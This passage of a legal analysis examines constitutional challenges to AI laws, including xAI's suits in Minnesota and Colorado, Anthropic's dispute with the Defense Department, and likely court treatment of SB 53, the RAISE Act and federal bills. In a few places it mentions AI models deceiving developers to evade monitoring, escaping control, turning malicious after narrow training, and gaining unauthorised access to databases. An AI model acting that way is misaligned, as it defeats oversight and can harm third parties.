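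The Eighth Circuit's order may stop enforcement only against xAI, because that is all xAI had asked Frank for. In that case, Minnesota can still enforce the ban against the small apps that openly advertise nudification. News reports, however, described the whole law as on hold. The attorney general's office said it strongly disagreed with the order and would continue to defend the law. The appeal was still under review on 4 November, according to Kosseff.

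Minnesota has also asked Frank to dismiss the case, but both sides agreed in August to postpone that request. If the Eighth Circuit decides the appeal only on the question of delay, Frank may still have to give the first ruling on the speech claim.

### The Justice Department's part in the case

The U.S. Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before Frank's hearing. Such a filing gives the federal government's views without making it a party. Constantin (2026) notes in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no position on the injunction. Klasfeld's description of Frank's ruling as a defeat for the department is therefore a little overstated, although the department clearly sympathized with xAI.

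The department argued that federal law addresses many of the same harms more narrowly, and that differing state rules could slow the AI industry in a race with foreign adversaries. Neither point makes Minnesota's law unconstitutional, because states may regulate more strictly than Congress unless federal law overrides them, and the First Amendment does not protect an industry's growth. The comparison with federal law could still help xAI under strict scrutiny by showing that a less restrictive measure exists. The ACLU of Minnesota and FIRE, which have no stake in the industry's growth, also thought some of the law's language went too far, according to Klasfeld.

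The filing was part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws. The department set it up in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). The government went further in Colorado, where it joined xAI's lawsuit as a party, than it later did in Minnesota.

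### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination (PPC Land, 2026). High-risk systems are those that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June.

In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the law an effort to embed Colorado's "preferred views" in AI systems, and quoted the warning in *Moody* about governments that try to perfect private speech. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the company argued that it would have to change Grok's training, instructions and answers to match the state's position on contested subjects. It also objected to required disclosures about how developers reduce bias, and asserted users' right to receive information. One of its main precedents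 was *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

The speech claim would be strong if Colorado had dictated how Grok answers questions about race or gender, but it is much weaker for a program that scores loan applications. Rejecting a loan applicant is a decision, and anti-discrimination laws have long applied to such decisions even when a person communicates them in words. But the same general-purpose model can do both jobs, so a duty to correct its lending decisions might also affect its answers elsewhere. xAI would have needed evidence of that effect.

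xAI made three other constitutional claims. It argued that the law interfered with interstate commerce, that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care" were too vague, and that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts how governments may classify people by race and other characteristics. As Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, explains, xAI objected to an exemption for systems that expand a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

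The Justice Department intervened on 24 April under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allows the attorney general to join important equal-protection cases. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the department's allegation that Colorado both compelled developers to discriminate by protected characteristics and permitted them to do so for the sake of diversity. This claim did not concern speech, so a court could have accepted it and voided part of the law without deciding whether an AI model's output is speech.

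Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). A repeal normally makes a request to block the old law moot, so the courts will probably not decide xAI's claims unless Colorado keeps the disputed duties in another statute. Under the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Lackey*, the company could not recover its legal fees without a final judgment. The lawsuit does not fully explain the repeal, because a proposed amendment was already public on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued.

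### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic made a different kind of speech claim when it sued the Defense Department in March 2026. The company had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, which Anthropic argued was punishment for its public position.

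Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco agreed that the government had probably retaliated against the company, and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, also in an interim ruling, refused to suspend a related designation that the department had made under a separate procurement law.

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that officials penalised it for protected speech. Its executives' public statements are plainly speech, so the judge did not have to decide whether Claude's answers are too. The claim also challenged a decision against one company, not a safety rule that applies to every developer.

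## Which AI safety rules a constitutional claim could delay or void

xAI's lawsuits concern training data, discrimination and nude images, not the danger that an AI model might help to kill large numbers of people. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about that danger. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no lawsuit against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Any forecast of how courts would treat these laws therefore has to start from older cases about other products.

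### State laws and federal bills

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a large developer must:

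- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments whenever it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

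The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and make developers liable for some harm. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards but, like the other two, would let the government block dangerous models.

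### Published frameworks and incident reports

A company challenging SB 53's framework requirement would call it compelled speech. The statute requires the company to describe its approach to ten subjects, including setting risk thresholds, using outside assessors and securing unreleased model weights. The company could compare this list to the categories in AB 587, the content-moderation law that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

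California would answer that the company writes the framework and picks the thresholds, so the state only makes it describe its own practices. The legislature also found that the major developers already publish such documents voluntarily, which shows that the burden is small but makes a mandate look less necessary. The legislature wanted one because some developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Judge Bernal about AB 2013, the training-data law, a court would probably apply the *Central Hudson* test to the framework requirement, which would have a good chance of passing.

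Incident-reporting rules are even less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The reports go to a state agency, and both states exempt them from public-records law. Most concern harm that has already happened, so companies report facts rather than predictions. A company cannot withhold a report by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has long held that corporations do not have that right.

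Deception by a model requires more judgment to report than the other incidents SB 53 covers. A company must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers may disagree about whether a model deceived anyone and how much the risk grew, so a vagueness claim would have its best chance against this rule. An earlier federal draft left out deception but covered incidents that had harmed nobody, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

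### A facial suit against SB 53's risk summaries

Suppose a large developer plans to release a new model in March 2027 and does not want to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It brings a facial challenge in federal court in California and asks for a preliminary injunction.

**Standing.** The company has to publish the summary by the release date, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The threat of enforcement is probably credible, as it was in xAI's case over AB 2013, unless the state promises not to enforce the duty. The suit is not premature, because the duty does not depend on any future regulation.

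The comparison that *Moody* requires would be much easier than for a social media law, because few companies meet the thresholds and the duty covers one kind of document. A summary might include measurements, such as a model's score on a test of virology knowledge, and forecasts, such as the company's view that the model could not escape its control. The company must show that the duty to publish forecasts and opinions substantially outweighs the duty to publish measurements. It would argue that every risk assessment ends in an opinion.

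The closest precedent on the level of scrutiny favours the company. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the reports required by California's child-safety design code. Like SB 53's summaries, those reports made companies assess a risk and describe what they did about it. The company would also cite the November 2026 climate ruling, in which the same court objected to a duty to forecast financial risk.

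California would reply that the design code had companies judge what other people should read, whereas SB 53 concerns whether their own product can help somebody build a weapon. A developer may conclude that the risk is low and need not adopt the state's opinion. The state would then call the summaries commercial speech, like the drug makers' price explanations in *Stolfi*.

That label fits SB 53 less well than AB 2013. Buyers are not SB 53's main audience, though a bank choosing a model might well read a risk summary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. A court that took this description literally might find that the summaries have too little to do with commerce for the label to apply.

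No judge is likely to doubt that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about tailoring. SB 53 lets developers send California their assessments of internally used models in confidence, and the company would ask why it cannot do the same with its other assessments. The state could answer that the public uses released models, that independent researchers can check published claims, and that the company may redact trade secrets and security details. This answer would probably satisfy *Central Hudson*, but it might not satisfy strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that confidential reports would not work.

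SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer that has already published summaries for earlier models would struggle to show irreparable harm, especially since xAI lost over a shorter delay in Minnesota. It would have a better case if the attorney general had recently demanded more detail.

If a company won a constitutional challenge to SB 53's duty to summarise risk assessments and their results, the judge would stop the attorney general from enforcing that duty against it. Its competitors would still have to publish their summaries. SB 53 has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down part of it, so the framework and incident-reporting requirements and the whistleblower protections would survive. The company would still have to carry out the assessments its framework promises, and still could not make materially false statements about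 catastrophic risk.

The judge would probably refuse the injunction, because some of the required content is plainly factual and the Ninth Circuit has been strict about facial challenges. The pending decision on AB 2013 could change this prediction. An as-applied suit over a particular opinion that the state had demanded would have a better chance.

### Required testing and outside audits

A rule that requires a developer to test its model compels conduct rather than speech, much like a rule that requires carmakers to run crash tests. The government would argue that the First Amendment hardly applies unless the company also has to publish the results.

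A developer could respond that a test it must pass will change what its model says. Although Mark and Scher (2025) favour regulation, they take this objection seriously in *Governing AI R&D*. They cite research where training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and other work suggesting that safety training can worsen a model's political slant. The argument is plausible, but a company would need evidence that the required test had this effect on its own model. Without it, a court would probably treat changes in the model's other answers as incidental.

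The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan introduced in July would have required an annual independent audit of developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Companies already pay outside accountants to audit their finances. An audit opinion is also the auditor's speech, so a developer could object on free-speech grounds mainly to being required to publish it.

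The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators raise a different problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but it had recognised only four, including firearms dealing and mining. An AI company could therefore argue that Congress cannot let officials examine its systems whenever they like. Congress could probably avoid the problem by letting the company ask a judge to review a disputed demand before it has to comply.

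### Limits on computing power

The SAFE AI Act would let a centre in the Commerce Department limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs used to develop it, such as computing power.

In its Colorado complaint, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. A company fighting a limit on computing power could also cite *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. Such a tax can weaken the press even if it doesn't regulate what newspapers print.

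The government's main precedent would be *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It held that the government may regulate conduct that has an expressive side if it meets four conditions:

- the Constitution gives it power over the subject;
- the rule furthers an important interest;
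- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- the rule restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

The law in *O'Brien* would also have applied to a man who burned his draft card at home to keep warm. A limit on computing operations would likewise apply whether the model was going to write poems or predict the weather, so *O'Brien* fits it well. Mark and Scher go further and place hardware outside the First Amendment altogether. That is too simple, because paper and ink are physical supplies too, and the First Amendment still applied to them in the newspaper case.

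A limit on capabilities is more vulnerable to a free speech claim, because officials would have to measure a language model's abilities largely by what it writes, and a company could argue that the officials were restricting knowledge. Either kind of limit would probably survive if the government tied it to a specific danger.

### Approval before release

A licensing rule for AI models would raise the problem of prior restraint. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require the government's permission before publication, because the public may never learn what officials suppressed. If the government instead punishes a publication afterwards, a jury can read it before reaching a verdict.

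Courts are most suspicious of orders that forbid a publication outright. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to prove that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A judge in Wisconsin found such a danger in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, and no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

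Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, and the leading case on it is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system made it too easy for officials to suppress a lawful film by delay. The Court required three safeguards: the censor must go to court and prove the film is unprotected, any restraint before then must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. The Ninth Circuit judges who sided with Bernstein found similar faults in the government's export licences for encryption software.

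A developer would argue that the MONITOR Act restricts chatbots the way Maryland restricted films. Officials who withhold approval because of one dangerous ability also block millions of lawful answers. This argument depends on whether a model's output is protected speech, a question the order in *Garcia* left open.

The government would compare its licence to the approval of a drug or an aircraft. It could also cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in public parks. The Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards there, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. The Court still required standards clear enough for a court to enforce.

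Mark and Scher think that licensing can survive even if the First Amendment protects AI models. They recommend clear criteria, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. That requirement is hard to reconcile with their proposal that developers prove their models safe before release, as drug makers do. In a 1990 case about adult businesses, three justices thought that a city need not bear the burden of justifying a refusal when it licenses a business without judging content. Congress could rely on that view, but a majority of the Court did not adopt it.

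Quick decisions would also be difficult, because evaluators may need months to test a new model, while the film reviews at issue in *Freedman* could be done in an afternoon. A licensing law with published criteria, a firm deadline and a quick appeal could well survive, but probably not one that let an official wait indefinitely. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders to halt a model would also be easier to defend if they expired unless a judge renewed them.

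### Limits on releasing model weights

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, run it without the company's safeguards and retrain it. A developer would argue that releasing weights is publication. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and others build on them, so a ban on releasing them resembles the export rules on Bernstein's encryption program.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms for training a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights. They compare weights to object code, because weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and nobody debates them one by one. But researchers exchange whole sets of weights, and some study the numbers closely, so a plaintiff could gather evidence that weights communicate something. In the Third Circuit, the plaintiff would have to include those facts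 in its complaint.

Even if weights are speech, the government could cite the Second Circuit's ruling on the program for decrypting DVDs. It would say that it objects to what the weights make a computer do, and a court would then apply intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher also cite a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech. The judge let the prosecution go ahead.

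The balance of harms also favours the government, because a company cannot recall weights that people have copied, as it could withdraw an app. But if somebody else has already released similar weights, a restriction does little good, as in the hydrogen bomb case, and a court may doubt that it is necessary.

Courts would probably uphold a rule limited to models that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They would be less likely to uphold a ban on all large open models, and they would probably strike down a ban on publishing research about those models unless the government had very strong evidence.

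### Bans on dangerous outputs

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is the existing law closest to a rule against dangerous AI answers, but no court has yet decided whether it is valid. A ban on instructions for biological weapons would ordinarily face strict scrutiny if a court treated model output as speech.

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids "material support" for foreign groups that the State Department has designated as terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups, in Turkey and Sri Lanka, how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court agreed that the government was restricting speech based on its content, but upheld the ban 6–3. It deferred to Congress and the executive branch, which had concluded that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence,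 and did not require proof that this training would lead to an attack.

Mark and Scher would apply this reasoning to AI, because a dangerous model could also give violent groups resources they lack. The comparison is useful for judging what evidence of future harm a court might accept, but it fits the speech itself less well. The Court emphasised that the ban covered only help coordinated with a designated group and left independent advocacy legal. A chatbot that answers a stranger's question, or a company that posts model weights for everyone, is not coordinating with terrorists. The Court also deferred to the federal government, which conducts foreign policy, so a state could claim much less deference.

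A better model for such a ban is a 1999 federal law that makes it a crime to teach somebody to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans to use it that way. An AI law could also require knowledge, by punishing a developer that learns of a failure and does nothing. It could exempt information that is already public in a similar form, as SB 53 does. Courts would probably uphold a ban with both limits but strike down a ban on "harmful" answers about chemistry.

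Scholars who disagree about whether AI output is protected speech might still agree on whether a narrow rule about weapons is constitutional. They would probably disagree about a rule on misinformation or extremist views, for which Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would require a much stronger reason from the government than Salib would.

### Liability for harm

Whether the First Amendment limits liability depends largely on what the model did. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the developer could hardly argue that the intrusion was speech, so a court would probably let a claim for the damage proceed.

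Liability for advice is a harder question. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, holding that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts and that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers.

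A chatbot's developer falls between the two publishers. It does not want to help a poisoner, but it trained and tested the product that generated the instructions. As with Minnesota's nudification ban, a duty of reasonable care would be easier to defend than strict liability.

Companies would also find it hard to delay a liability law. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court mostly refused to let abortion clinics bring an advance challenge to a Texas law that private citizens enforced through lawsuits. If no official enforces a law, there may be nobody a judge can order not to enforce it. A developer would then have to wait to be sued and argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional.

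The ratings in the table below are predictions. They assume a carefully written law unless the table says otherwise.

| Rule | Likely test | Closest precedent | Risk that a court blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and risk summaries | *Central Hudson*; strict scrutiny if a court sees them as opinions | The Ninth Circuit's design-code ruling | Medium |
| Incident reports to an agency | *Central Hudson* or milder | *Stolfi* | Low |
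| Testing and audits | Little speech review; Fourth Amendment for inspections | *Patel* | Low |
| Limits on computing power | *O'Brien* | *O'Brien* | Low |
| Approval before release | *Freedman* safeguards if officials judge content | *Freedman* | Medium; high without deadlines |
| Limits on releasing weights | Intermediate scrutiny | The DVD case | Medium |
| Bans on dangerous outputs | Strict scrutiny | *Humanitarian Law Project* | Medium; high if broad |
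| Liability for harm | Ordinary tort rules for actions; speech limits for advice | *Winter* and *Rice* | Low for actions, medium for advice |

### The interstate-commerce claim

Companies can also argue that a state is regulating the whole country. Developers usually release one model nationwide, so a California rule may determine what people in Ohio can use. xAI made an interstate-commerce claim against Colorado, and President Trump's December 2025 order named such claims as one ground for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

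The Supreme Court made this argument much harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The producers argued that the ban would force farms elsewhere to change, but they did not claim that it favoured California's own farmers. The Court rejected their claim and held that such out-of-state effects do not by themselves make a law invalid.

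The justices disagreed about a second argument, that a state law can be unconstitutional if it imposes costs on other states out of proportion to its local benefits. Most of them kept some form of that test, so a company could still use it. But SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and publishing a report costs much less than rebuilding a barn. The state deadlines do not conflict, because a company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit.

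The claim would therefore probably fail against either law. It would be more serious if one state required approval before release and this delayed a model everywhere, or if two states imposed duties and no company could meet both states' duties at once. A federal law does not face this problem, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

### Drafting choices that lower the risk

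Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect each disclosure to a product and its use, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For SB 53, that would mean asking which tests a developer ran, what the scores were and which safeguards it added. A developer could still publish its own conclusion, but the state would not dictate the terms.

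A legislature can also require companies to send the most sensitive reports confidentially to a regulator. Sokhansanj calls this option, together with SB 53's permission to redact trade secrets, a "safety valve" against claims that the state has taken a company's property. It gives less protection against speech claims. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the reports in California's design code even though they were confidential. Confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking the reports.

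SB 53's severability clause is useful partly because the statute sets out its duties separately, so a judge can remove one without rewriting the others. As a fallback, a legislature could require companies to send the regulator any report that a court says they need not publish, so that officials would still have it during an appeal. Without this fallback, an injunction could keep information about fast-improving models from both regulators and the public for months. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer supporting California in the AB 2013 case, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

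Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. That would give regulators time to write clear rules, but also give a company ample time to ask a judge to block them.

States have lost several speech cases because they could not show that a harm was real or that milder measures would fail. When California passed SB 53, the legislature cited "concern" that advanced models could pose catastrophic risks. Legislators can now be more specific, because Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A state that wants its law to survive strict scrutiny should put such incidents in the legislative record, explain why voluntary reporting did not prevent them, and show how each duty would help.
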